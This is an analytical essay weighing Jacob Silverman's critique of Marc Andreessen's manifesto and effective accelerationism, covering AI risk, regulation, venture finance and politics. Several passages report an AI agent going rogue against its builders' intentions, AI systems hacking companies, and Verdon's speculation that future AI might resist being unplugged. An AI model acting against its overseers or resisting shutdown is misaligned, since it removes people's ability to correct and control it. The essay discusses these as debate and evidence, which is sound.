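# Jacob Silverman's critique of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto and effective accelerationism

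## What Andreessen and the effective accelerationists argue

Jacob Silverman is an American journalist and, according to the WhoWhatWhy podcast, a contributing editor at The New Republic and The Baffler. He wrote *Terms of Service*, about social media, and co-wrote *Easy Money*, about cryptocurrency fraud. His book *Gilded Rage* (2025) follows the move to the right among Silicon Valley's richest men. Publishers Weekly lists Marc Andreessen, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel among its subjects.

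Andreessen helped write Mosaic, one of the first popular web browsers, and later co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that buys stakes in young companies, most of which fail, in the hope that a few will multiply in value. On 16 October 2023 he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an essay of about 5,000 words. Techno-optimism is his name for the view that technology, driven by free markets, solves nearly every material problem and that nobody should hold it back. He calls it a material philosophy, not a political one, and says it has adherents on the left and the right. Fortune (2023) nonetheless described the manifesto as a political-economic tract, which seems fair, since a claim that nobody should slow technology is a claim about what governments may do.

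### From growth to "a form of murder"

Andreessen argues that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that a society that stops growing starts fighting over what it already has. He writes that growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations in developed countries are shrinking and natural resources have physical and political limits, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth. In his account, technology raises productivity, the amount people can make with given labour and materials, and higher productivity raises wages and lowers prices.

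Andreessen argues that markets are the best way to direct technological development. He follows the economist Friedrich Hayek in holding that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among buyers and sellers, where no central planner can collect it. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of the value it produces, while the other 98% goes to everyone else. The estimate counts against the view that new technology chiefly moves money to the rich, but it is an average, so it doesn't show whether a particular technology does more good than harm. Andreessen doesn't want to abolish the welfare state, because he sees no conflict between profits and a system that protects the vulnerable: markets create the wealth that pays for it.

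Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver" and says it could prevent deaths from causes including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die whom AI would have saved is "a form of murder".

Without the word "murder", this is an ordinary argument and a good one. Officials have more reason to fear approving a harmful drug than delaying a useful one. When a regulator approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and their families can sue. When it delays a useful drug for two years, people also die, but nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved.

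Andreessen's own example is nuclear power. He recalls that President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by the year 2000, but the country didn't build them. He blames the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that protective measures shouldn't wait for proof of harm, and calls the outcome "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". Much of the electricity came from coal instead, which pollutes the air and harms people even when the plants run normally. Andreessen also says that the principle's inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power, but this history is too simple. Legal scholars usually trace the principle to West German environmental policy of the 1970s, and American utilities cancelled reactors partly because costs overran and demand fell short of forecasts. His broader argument still holds, since caution about one hazard can increase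 another.

AI may differ from nuclear power because the worst reactor accident is regional, while many people who worry about AI think its worst accident would be global and final. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay leads to 10 million deaths, and that going ahead without it adds some chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. Delay then saves lives on balance if it lowers that chance by more than one in 800. So even if catastrophe is unlikely, Andreessen's case against delay works only if the risk is close to zero or delay would barely reduce it.

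The manifesto offers little on either point and instead lists enemies. Andreessen describes a "mass demoralization campaign" that has run for six decades under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "social responsibility", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "trust and safety", the last being the usual name for the departments of internet companies that deal with abuse, fraud and harmful content. He also lists corruption, monopolies, cartels and the "know-it-all credentialed expert worldview", which he considers unelected, unaccountable and safe from the consequences of its errors. He says the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but he keeps to this only loosely, since he attributes the ideas to *ressentiment*, a mixture of bitterness and rage that has "captured" those who hold them.

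### His replies to the fear of AI

Andreessen makes his case about risk in an earlier essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, which Andreessen Horowitz published on 6 June 2023. He told the podcast Stratechery that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington", as Rachel Shin (2023) reported in Fortune. The timing supports his account. In March the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, had called for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and in May leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had signed a statement on the risk of extinction. Asparouhova (2024), in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, points out that this was odd because people in technology usually promote what they build and leave the worrying to others.

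Andreessen opens by noting that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet each set off a moral panic, and the world did not end. He is more careful here than in the manifesto, granting that many technologies have done harm and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to fear. The historical record is a reason to discount predictions of ruin, but it is a poor guide to extinction in particular, because only people who survived past dangers can look back on them.

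In his June essay, Andreessen makes two arguments against the fear that AI will kill everyone. The first is that the fear is a "category error". Evolution gave animals a drive to survive, he says, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. The second is that the fear is unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is and what would show that it was false. The demand for tests is reasonable, and anyone who wants to restrict AI ought to try to meet it. The toaster comparison is less convincing. A chess program isn't alive and has no wish to win, yet it beats nearly everyone who plays it. The worry in AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, is about machines that pursue a target in the way a chess program does, whether or not they are alive.

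Andreessen's reply to concerns about harmful speech draws on the fights over social media. He concedes that no country permits all speech and that no platform could. But he argues that once a company has a framework for removing the worst material, agencies and pressure groups demand that it remove more. He sees "AI alignment" as the same framework under a new name, with higher stakes because he expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world". His objection is still a valid warning about who gets to set the limits, but it misses much of the work on alignment, since many researchers use the term to mean getting a system to do what people intend.

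Andreessen answers the economic objections with textbook arguments. He argues that people who fear mass unemployment assume a fixed amount of work, when in fact machines lower prices, customers spend what they save on other things, and that spending creates new jobs. On inequality, he argues that the owner of a technology earns most by selling it to everyone, as Tesla did when it moved from an expensive sports car to cheaper models. He goes further than this evidence allows when he says that technology "never will" destroy jobs, even if AI could replace all human labour. That claim assumes new industries would keep hiring people after machines could do the work, which is the point in dispute.

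The danger Andreessen accepts is that AI will help bad people do bad things. He proposes to meet it with existing laws against hacking, terrorism and bioweapons, and by using AI for defence. If a new bad use turns up, he says, "we ban that use". He objects to limits on developing AI, not to limits on how people use it, and he thinks limiting development would help China win what he regards as a race. Punishing misuse works well enough when a society can absorb the first few cases and learn from them, but it does much less about irreversible harm.

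### Rules that protect the incumbents

Andreessen's most durable argument is about who benefits from regulation. He takes it from the history of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists campaigned for the ban because they thought drinking was wicked, while bootleggers wanted it because they made money selling illegal alcohol. Economists use the term regulatory capture when an industry bends the rules that are supposed to restrain it. In AI, a large company can easily afford a licence or an audit that can put a start-up out of business.

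His evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks are now much larger. That's suggestive, but some of them had bought failing rivals in 2008, before the law existed, and Andreessen doesn't try to show how big they would have become without it.

Andreessen also writes that AI safety researchers are paid for their warnings, so some of the Baptists are bootleggers too, and he likens the rest to an apocalyptic cult. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, has a good answer to the wider theory that such warnings serve the AI companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Alexander adds that the company leaders who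 warn about AI did so before they had companies. This refutes the idea that the fear is a marketing plan. It doesn't answer the prediction that rules written in good faith will end up serving the largest firms, which Andreessen says happens "even when the Baptists are right".

The point has since become the core of a political programme. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, call bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups and American technological supremacy as important as any other political issue. Andreessen's firm returned to the 2023 case on AI risk in January 2026, when it reissued The a16z Show's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a conversation in which he defends the June essay to one of his partners.

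### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) arrives at much the same policy from a very different starting point. It is an online movement whose members want the world to develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible and has close ties to AI safety. The name appeared in May 2022 in a tweet from an anonymous account called Beff Jezos. Asparouhova traces the movement to late-night conversations during the pandemic among engineers who felt stifled at large companies and were tired of hearing that their work did harm. In December 2023, Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and founded Extropic, a start-up that designs computing hardware for AI.

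By then Andreessen was openly sympathetic to effective accelerationism. He had put "e/acc" in his Twitter handle, as 404 Media noted, and the manifesto's list of "patron saints" begins with the accounts of Verdon and his anonymous co-founder, bayeslord.

The movement's two favourite insults are "doomer", for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, and "decel", short for "decelerationist", for someone who wants to slow or regulate it. Many people fit only one of these labels, since you can think extinction very unlikely and still want outside inspectors in the laboratories. The founders are less hostile to safety work than their slogans suggest. Bayeslord has complained about being told that e/acc opposes alignment research, and calls reliability engineering "valuable work".

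*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) offers a "physics-first view" of effective accelerationism, and Verdon explains the reasoning in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. Under the second law of thermodynamics, entropy (roughly, disorder) tends to increase in the universe as a whole. Living things stay orderly by taking in free energy (energy that can do work) and giving off heat. Verdon follows the physicist Jeremy England in thinking that life arose because of this, and says that arrangements of matter better at capturing energy and shedding heat are "exponentially more likely". He applies this idea to companies, markets and civilisations. On his view, the universe already tends towards growth, and civilisations use intelligence to find more energy for it.

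England's proposal is a hypothesis about how matter organises itself, and it gives little support for any particular economic policy. Even if the tendency is real, nobody has a duty to assist it. Rivers tend to flood valleys, and people build dams to prevent that. It's also a little strange to campaign for a process whose engine "cannot be stopped", according to a line of the e/acc manifesto quoted in Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising*. Verdon's explanation is "hyperstition", the idea that believing in a future makes it more likely, so that optimism helps and gloom does damage. This is plausible enough for investment and morale. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold, he extended it to claim that people make AI doom less likely when they stop thinking about it, but engineers prevent bridge collapses by studying how bridges can fail.

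Verdon has a better argument that doesn't depend on thermodynamics. Any system that has to adapt must divide its effort between using what it knows and exploring what it doesn't. A central authority, however intelligent, can try far fewer things than thousands of independent companies and researchers can. Andreessen takes a similar point from Hayek. In the Manifold interview, Verdon used this argument against a worldwide halt to AI. He said that a government would need control over computing everywhere to enforce a halt, and that such power attracts the people least fit to hold it. He would rather spread AI widely, largely through open-source software, because he thinks the greatest danger is one company or country getting far ahead of the rest. Anyone who proposes a global halt has to answer this argument, but it is much weaker against a law that requires developers to test a model before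 selling it.

Andreessen and Verdon disagree most about what growth is for. Andreessen promises higher wages, cheaper goods and longer lives, and insists that "all the machines work for us". Verdon would measure a civilisation by the free energy it captures. He wants a "substrate-agnostic" morality, which gives biological life no special standing, and says that in physics suffering is "not even an objective thing". He expects some machines to end up with no connection to human beings, and is at peace with that. A reader could agree with everything Andreessen writes about medicine and still find Verdon's view appalling.

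Andreessen and Verdon also disagree about whether AI might develop motives of its own. Andreessen calls the idea a "superstitious handwave". Verdon says that present systems have little or no interest in their own survival, but that later ones might acquire it, and that people who threaten to unplug them could then start a war between humans and machines.

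## Silverman on experts, regulation and AI safety

Silverman discusses Andreessen's manifesto in the fourth chapter of *Gilded Rage*, where he argues that Andreessen, Musk, Thiel and the investor David Sacks belong to a single class whose money, friendships and politics are increasingly aligned. He treats Andreessen as the clearest theorist of that class's beliefs, according to *Gilded Rage, de Jacob Silverman*, a chapter-by-chapter summary on the Brazilian journalist Pedro Doria's website.

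Silverman criticizes Andreessen rather than Verdon. He mentions neither effective accelerationism nor "decels" in his long October 2025 interview with the economist Paul Krugman, or in the passages from his book that readers have collected in Goodreads' *Gilded Rage Quotes*. Applying his argument to the e/acc movement therefore means extending it.

### Who counts as the elite

Silverman quotes the manifesto's attack on credentialed experts. He responds that Andreessen didn't consider that "unelected technocrats remaking the world in their image from a luxurious hilltop redoubt" might describe venture capitalists.

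The reply is a good joke but a weaker argument than it seems. If investors are as unaccountable as experts, that doesn't make the experts more accountable. But the reply does show that Andreessen can't object to unelected power as such, and has to explain why an investor's power is better than an official's.

Andreessen's explanation is that experts never suffer for their errors. An investor who backs a bad company loses money, while an official who blocks a useful drug usually keeps the job. Much of this argument depends on whether investors do suffer for theirs. Silverman's best evidence that they don't is the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. Start-ups and venture funds kept far more there than the $250,000 per depositor that the government insures, and after a weekend of public alarm from investors, the government guaranteed all of it. Silverman says this spared the bank and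 its partners in the industry from taking responsibility, and that the American people bore the losses. He overstates this, since the bank's shareholders lost their investment, its chief executive lost his job, and the regulator billed other banks for the cost. But the depositors who had ignored the insurance limit lost nothing, and Sacks apparently thought the government should have stepped in from the start.

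Andreessen also argues that power lies with the professional-managerial class and that billionaires aren't the real elite. Barbara and John Ehrenreich coined the term in 1977 for educated, salaried people, such as lawyers, administrators and academics, who own little but have considerable authority. James Burnham, one of the manifesto's patron saints, made an earlier version of the argument on the right in 1941, when he wrote that managers were replacing owners as the ruling class.

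This has some merit, since a planning department can stop a rich man's building. Andreessen has also complained that elite universities send radicals into technology companies. In *The shifting politics of Big Tech*, a largely admiring review of *Gilded Rage*, Walker (2026) cites a case that supports this complaint. Google dismissed the programmer James Damore for an essay about its "Ideological Echo Chamber", and several employees then sued the company for bias against conservatives, among others. Silverman told Krugman that he doubts left-wing ideas ever had a major effect on the industry, but the Damore case suggests they had some. Still, Google's management held the power to dismiss employees, whatever their politics. It dismissed Damore and later fired employees who protested against the company's contracts with Israel.

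Silverman responds that Andreessen has relabelled the owners as outsiders. He mocks the idea that a rich, well-connected man on a podcast is "actually pretty powerless, culturally marginal, easily canceled", when that man may have helped create the interface through which people are listening to him. Andreessen says the professional class is "aggrieved" because nobody appreciates it properly. Silverman thinks this describes the billionaires, who already had vast wealth and also wanted recognition as "great capitalists contributing to History".

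The claim about power is easier to check than the psychology. Professionals mostly refuse particular proposals under rules that someone else wrote, and their employers can replace them. A billionaire can buy the company, as Musk did with Twitter, or help remove the official, as Sacks did in the 2022 recall of San Francisco's district attorney, Chesa Boudin. A planning officer has no comparable way to remove a billionaire. Silverman has the stronger argument here, although it doesn't settle whether the planning officer was right about the building.

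In the Krugman interview, Silverman says more bluntly that Andreessen talks a lot about how much he hates experts, and that rich technologists tend to think they are the first to discover an idea. He calls this a kind of epistemological narrowness that becomes troubling when billionaires act on it. Krugman asks whether it is contradictory to claim to know more than everyone else while rejecting expertise. Silverman thinks so, and adds that these men do respect some experts, namely their friends. One of his examples is Travis Kalanick, the former head of Uber, who described using a chatbot to reach the edge of known quantum physics and called this "vibe physics".

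Silverman also suggested that people who expect AI to replace every profession have little reason to respect any of them. Krugman pointed out that the contempt was older than ChatGPT, and Silverman conceded this. The charge of arrogance does not address Andreessen's more respectable reason for distrusting experts, which is Hayek's argument that knowledge is scattered among many people. But that argument should also worry a small circle of investors who take advice mainly from one another.

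### AGI as an article of faith

In a passage on Goodreads, Silverman writes that the AI industry, with its "faith in a utopian salvation", "sounded a lot like religion". He is especially scornful of the promise that AI will bring gains nobody can yet imagine, because the people making it don't have to say what the gains are.

Chapter 15 applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to the summary *Gilded Rage, de Jacob Silverman*, believers see AGI as the final invention, a machine that will solve every human problem unless it destroys us first. In their view, "regulation becomes a sinful delay", and slowing down becomes a crime against everyone who would have benefited. The quoted wording is the summary's and may not be Silverman's.

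The reasoning he describes resembles Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that if heaven is infinitely good, even a small chance of reaching it outweighs any earthly sacrifice. If AGI takes heaven's place, no ordinary harm could justify a delay. But by the same reasoning, a small chance of an infinite loss would justify stopping all AI research tomorrow, so the wager gives no reason to choose between continuing and stopping.

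Andreessen reasons this way only some of the time. His claim that delaying AI is a form of murder depends on AI preventing some car crashes and some deaths from disease, which it could do without being generally intelligent. He comes closer to the view Silverman attacks when he calls AI a universal problem solver.

Andreessen likens AI safety researchers to an apocalyptic cult, so he and Silverman each compare a belief they reject to a religion. The newsletter Disconnect does the same when it mocks the manifesto for asking readers to trust "the prophets of techno-optimism". These comparisons capture a tone of voice and may explain why some people are so certain, but they can't show that a forecast is false, because that depends on what AI systems can do.

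In his interview with Silverman, Krugman recalled a recent claim that an AI model had solved open mathematical problems, when it had found existing solutions in obscure papers. Silverman called this remarkable. It was a fair reason to distrust that announcement, but one false claim from 2025 doesn't show what later systems can do.

The comparison with religion is weakest where it implies that AI is mostly hype, because how well AI works is a factual question whose answer changes as the systems improve. The comparison is stronger as a criticism of the claim that nobody should be allowed to slow AI down. Supporters of that claim still have to argue for it however capable AI becomes, and greater capability may even be a reason for more care.

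Silverman isn't against technology in general, either. He told Krugman that "amazing things" were happening in medical research, mentioned the work on mRNA, and complained that the industry's investors gave this research less attention than their life-extension projects. His complaint is about priorities, and someone who thinks AI works very well could agree with it.

### Who decides, and what could go wrong

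Researchers who worry about AI risk have a different objection, which is that the technology itself could be dangerous. David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal who founded the nonprofit Evitable, wants regulation and moratoriums because "we need to mitigate the risk of extinction", he says in Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI*. The physicist Max Tegmark told Democracy Now! that AI systems now have goals of their own and can pursue them. If they are right, AI would be just as dangerous if a public utility or a charity controlled it.

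Silverman is concerned with who decides and who profits. In the interview accompanying Goodman (2026), *A Radicalized Silicon Valley Is Shaping Trump's AI Policies*, he describes billionaires angry that they lack "free rein" to remake the world as they wish, in AI as elsewhere. One can object to this because other people have to live in the world too, even if AI never hurts anyone. The objection is therefore not evidence that AI will cause harm.

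Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, shows how far apart the two positions can be. He was writing just after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that almost everyone at the leading laboratories saw a decent chance of AI killing us all by the end of the decade. Merchant says flatly that AI will not exterminate the human race. He thinks the conduct of the big technology companies is bad enough without that, and that the fear may help the movement against them. This is awkward, because a movement that gains support from a fear its own members think is false may lose that support when people stop believing it.

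The two objections also call for different remedies. A safety researcher might accept a world in which one heavily guarded laboratory builds all advanced AI, but Silverman presumably wouldn't. A government can also answer to voters without being cautious. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would promote superintelligence: "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." The next day, the unelected heads of AI companies asked world leaders for international regulation.

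Silverman can partly answer this, because he argues that Thiel and Sacks have helped shape Trump's approach to technology. The companies' request for rules needn't reassure him either. Stoller (2026) argues in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how they are governed. This is close to Silverman's view of unelected power, but it applies to companies that ask for rules as well as to investors who resist them.

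Molly White is similarly suspicious of both camps and, unlike Silverman, discusses effective accelerationism (e/acc) by name. In *Effective obfuscation*, published in her newsletter Citation Needed, she argues that e/acc and effective altruism both lend "a thin philosophical veneer to the industry's same old impulses". In her account, each can justify almost anything. An effective altruist can take a well-paid job at a weapons company and promise to give the money away, while an accelerationist can dismiss any harm by pointing to the cures that AI will bring. Both assume that AGI is close, and White thinks this helps the companies by drawing attention away from algorithmic bias, hidden labour and the erosion of artists' rights. She also asks where to find the billionaires who adopted one of these philosophies and then decided that their own fortunes were indefensible.

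It's a fair question to ask about Andreessen, but it works less well for the people who want to slow AI down. White grants that some effective altruists give away much of their income and live modestly. Democracy Now! reports that more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of leading AI companies have since asked the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace" the most advanced systems. A company might gain from rules that burden its rivals, but it's hard to see what an employee gains by asking the government to slow down the product that pays their salary. In a PBS interview on TPT, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar said that one of Anthropic's top scientists had publicly put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%.

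White's point about present harms is more convincing. Silverman similarly writes that AI companies took in practically every text and film available and decided it would be easier to ask forgiveness later, or pay a legal settlement, than to ask permission. But present and future harms don't exclude each other, since a company can take a novelist's work without asking and also build a system it can't control.

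Sincere fear can still be mistaken. Andreessen complained in 2023 that nobody had offered a testable hypothesis about dangerous AI. One such hypothesis is that some AI agents will act against the intentions of the people who built them. Tegmark thinks this has already happened, and told Democracy Now! that OpenAI's rogue agent was a "canary in the coal mine". In the interview on TPT, Ramkumar also mentioned AI systems hacking other companies. If a person told a system to hack, that is misuse, which Andreessen already accepts as a danger, whereas an agent that goes rogue is closer to what he called a category error.

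One rogue agent makes it harder to argue that people own and control the code and so needn't worry about AI killing everyone, though it comes nowhere near proving that AI will do so. Krueger told Democracy Now! that AI's power and complexity are growing much faster than people's current ability to supervise it. Better supervision would need specialists who understand these systems, the kind of credentialed expert whose outlook the manifesto lists among its enemies.

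## Whether investors' interests explain the ideas

Silverman also has an economic explanation for why technology investors resent limits on AI, starting with low interest rates. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve held its main rate near zero for most of the time until 2022. Pension funds and endowments that earned almost nothing on safe bonds looked for riskier investments, and many put money into venture capital. Low rates also make distant profits more valuable, and most start-ups have little else to offer investors. At 1% interest, $100 due in ten years is worth about $90 today, compared with about $61 at 5%. Silverman told the Phoenix Project, a San Francisco group, that start-ups that once raised millions began raising billions, and that investors' sense of their own historical importance grew with the sums.

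In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly, crypto prices crashed, and the exchange FTX turned out to be a fraud. According to *Gilded Rage, de Jacob Silverman*, Silverman sees the end of cheap money, more than any change in culture, as the industry's real turning point. He quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya saying "the companies suck", and takes this as an admission that many start-ups were weak businesses that depended on easy finance. AI then became the next object of speculation. Silverman told Krugman he had heard even Thiel describe AI as the only thing left, which Silverman thinks may show a "poverty of imagination".

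The last step in the argument is that rules that slow AI threaten the returns on this bet. Silverman mostly leaves this step implicit, and it depends on how venture funds make money.

Suppose a fund collects $100 million and puts $5 million into each of 20 start-ups. Twelve fail, seven return what the fund paid, and one grows until the fund's stake is worth $400 million. The fund ends up with $435 million, a profit of $335 million. Its managers typically keep a fifth of the profit, here $67 million, on top of a yearly fee. If a new law halves the value of the one winner, the managers' share drops to $27 million, a fall of about 60%, even though the other 19 companies are unaffected. An investor whose winner is an AI company therefore has good reason to care about AI law. But a law could also raise the winner's value by keeping rivals out.

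Andreessen's firm has large stakes in both AI and crypto. In January 2026 it raised more than $15 billion, the most in its history, according to NOX Ventures' *A16Z and the Capital Structure of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Andreessen Horowitz Bets $3B That AI's Real Value Lies Beneath the Hype* reports that the firm has committed about $3 billion to companies that make the underlying software for AI. Weiss (2026) reports in *Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm raises $2.2 billion for fifth venture fund* that the firm has raised $9.8 billion for crypto since 2018. A spokesperson said the new $2.2 billion fund would invest only in crypto.

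The cheap-money explanation also needs correcting. Cheap money may explain the boom of the 2010s, but a16z announced that the first quarter of 2026 was the largest ever for venture investment, when interest rates were well above zero. Investors who are excited enough will evidently fund a boom without cheap money. The firm also reported that the number of seed deals, the earliest investments in start-ups, was down 30% from the year before, while the total money invested in them had grown. That fits Silverman's view that the industry is concentrating its money in fewer bets.

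### "Why aren't you all building?"

Silverman's sharpest example is *It's Time to Build* (Andreessen, 2020), an essay from the first weeks of the pandemic, when New York City was asking for rain ponchos to use as medical gowns. Andreessen asked why Western countries could no longer make what they needed. He wanted far more housing and universities, automated factories, high-speed trains and thousands of nuclear reactors. He blamed inertia, regulatory capture and a lack of desire rather than a lack of money, since these fields were "highly lucrative already".

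Twelve days later, Andreessen's firm closed a $515 million crypto fund (Hackett, 2020, *Andreessen Horowitz doubles down on 'crypto' with new $515 million fund*). It later invested in companies that dealt in NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that people mostly used to trade pictures. Silverman pointed out to Krugman that Andreessen was investing heavily in crypto and NFTs while telling everyone else to build, and asked, "Well, why aren't you all building?"

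Andreessen has little basis for objecting to the question, because his essay tells readers to demand more of investors and to ask everyone they meet what they are building. He could reply that he was building. He had argued for Bitcoin in the New York Times in January 2014, and Hackett quotes Chris Dixon, who co-led the fund, comparing blockchains to cloud computing and the mobile internet, so the essay wasn't a cover for a sudden change of plan. Still, readers who had just been promised factories and reactors might not have expected an investment in a crypto lender.

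Andreessen could also say that the money went into software because regulators let people write software and don't let them build reactors. Silverman conceded that there were "probably economic reasons", and one that has little to do with regulators is that a venture fund relies on a few very large gains to cover its losses. A block of flats may earn a steady return for decades, but it can't grow eightyfold in value to make up for twelve failed investments. Houston has no conventional zoning and builds a great deal of housing, but developers and banks finance most of it, not venture funds. The firm would probably have preferred crypto even without any rules against building. That is a fair criticism of Andreessen as an investor, though he may still be right that cities should allow more housing.

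The firm has since moved somewhat closer to the essay's recommendations. It now has separate funds for biology and for "American Dynamism", its name for investment in areas such as defence and manufacturing.

### Whether AI is another crypto

Silverman calls AI a bubble, and his book treats it as a larger successor to the crypto boom. On current figures, the comparison fails in one important respect, because AI companies have customers who pay to use their products, whereas most buyers of crypto tokens hoped to resell them for more. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times that of a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. Its operating loss was $567 million, or roughly 3% of revenue. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn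 into shares.

OpenAI's figures for 2025 were much worse. It spent $34 billion and took in $13.07 billion, according to *The Silicon Valley Bubble (Part 2)* by Zitron, a longtime critic of the industry. Even so, $13 billion in revenue suggests that customers want the product.

A useful product can still attract too much investment. British railways in the 1840s and American internet companies in the 1990s both did, and people kept using trains and websites after investors lost their money. Michael Burry, known for predicting the American housing crash, has called OpenAI "the next Netscape, doomed and hemorrhaging cash", as quoted by The Daily Upside. Netscape was Andreessen's own company, and the web succeeded even though Netscape lost the browser market.

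The danger now comes from what the companies have promised to spend. According to the same filing, Anthropic had about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its revenue would have to keep growing very fast to cover that, and growth had already slowed from about 144% in one quarter to 47% in the next. In late November, according to Reuters, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Financing is circular when, for example, an AI company buys chips with money the chip maker invested in it. An AI crash could hurt lenders and pensioners who never chose to own AI shares, whereas the crash of 2022 mainly hurt people who had chosen to own crypto.

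Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's partner, has two replies, according to TBPN Digest's *Ben Horowitz* (2026). He points out that ChatGPT's revenue went from nothing to at least $15 billion in under three years, which is good evidence of demand. He also argues that bubbles burst only when nobody believes they are bubbles, so talk of a bubble is reassuring. This argument is much weaker, because plenty of people called internet shares a bubble in 1999 and they still crashed the following year.

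Silverman's argument about motive requires only that investors have a great deal of money at stake in AI, and they do, whether or not he is right to call it a bubble. The Daily Upside notes, however, that Andreessen's firm has stayed out of building data centres, so it has less direct exposure to the part of the boom that depends most on borrowing.

### The quarrel with Biden

On the WhoWhatWhy podcast, Silverman said that one of several things that turned these investors against the Biden administration was a proposed tax on unrealised gains, which are increases in the value of assets the owner hasn't sold. In the invented fund, the managers' $67 million exists only on paper until somebody buys the winning company's shares. At 25%, the rate Biden proposed, they would owe nearly $17 million before they had received anything. They might also wait years for a buyer, since Andreessen's firm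 expected to hold some of its early crypto investments for up to ten years. If the company failed in the meantime, they would have paid tax on money they never received.

The objection is a serious one to a crude version of the tax, but Biden's version, which Congress never passed, applied only to people worth more than $100 million and let those whose wealth was mostly in private companies postpone payment in return for a charge.

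Silverman thinks Lina Khan, who enforced competition law as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, was probably Biden's most effective appointee, and that her ideas could have helped the industry broadly, though not its most powerful companies. Venture investors had a particular reason to dislike her, because they often make their money by selling start-ups to very large companies, and she was suspicious of such sales. But start-ups also need protection from those companies, so her policy could help them as well as hurt them. The remaining grievance was the end of cheap money, which Silverman says wasn't necessarily Biden's doing, even if Biden got the blame.

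Silverman counters that the Biden years were "pretty good to the tech industry". The Nasdaq share index, which is weighted towards technology companies, rose by nearly half during Biden's term. But American venture investment roughly halved between 2021 and 2023, and the Securities and Exchange Commission sued Coinbase, a crypto exchange in which Andreessen's firm had invested. So Silverman is right about the industry as a whole, but he understates how much start-up investors had to complain about.

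His claim also weakens his own economic argument, because if business was good, these men had little financial reason to change sides. Silverman answers that they objected to what they saw as the first challenge to their power, and he told the Phoenix Project that "they don't want to be governed any more". That explains their politics by pride as much as by profit. He also told Krugman that some of them attached themselves to Trump partly out of "self-preservation", because investigations were closing in on them or their companies. His examples are Musk, Sacks and a group of crypto investors, and he doesn't show that Andreessen faced a similar legal threat.

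### What Andreessen says, and what a motive can prove

Andreessen gives his own account in a conversation with the Hoover Institution, recorded shortly before Trump's second inauguration. He says Silicon Valley used to live by an unspoken bargain he calls "the Deal". A founder built a company, got rich, gave the money away and was admired for all of it, and the government supported him. In his telling, the Deal began to break down in 2013, when young employees became activists and social media companies started writing rules on hate speech and misinformation. He still backed Hillary Clinton in 2016, and says he only began to seriously doubt his old side in 2018 or 2019.

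Andreessen has given other reasons elsewhere. Mind Matters quotes him complaining to the columnist Ross Douthat about "raw arbitrary enforcement" of regulation and government-mandated diversity policies. In The Free Press's *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he describes censorship of AI as "a million times more dangerous" than censorship of social media.

If Andreessen is right that the quarrel began in 2013, tight money can't explain how it started, because interest rates were near zero that year. But he was telling the story twelve years later, while advising the president-elect, and people tend to simplify their reasons for changing sides. His account of the Deal also supports Silverman more than Andreessen may have intended, because it describes what rich founders received, including admiration.

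Silverman sees sincere belief as well as cynicism. He told WhoWhatWhy that some of these men changed out of opportunism and others "more deeply and ideologically", and he described the motive to the Phoenix Project as "a blend". He is harsher in a remark quoted by The Decoder, where he says that technology leaders seem almost relieved to be "craven capitalists" again. In *Enshittification and the Bitterness of Billionaire Bros*, Krugman says that the billionaires' rage was both a performance meant to frighten politicians and real outrage at being criticised.

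Even a wholly selfish motive wouldn't show that Andreessen is wrong. A locksmith who tells you that your door is easy to force wants to sell you a lock, but he may still be right, so his motive is a reason to check the door yourself. Andreessen's investments are a good reason not to take his word that AI is safe or that it will never destroy jobs. They have no bearing on the estimate that creators capture about 2% of the value of new technology, which anyone can check. By the same reasoning, his remark that AI safety researchers are paid for their warnings doesn't show that the warnings are wrong.

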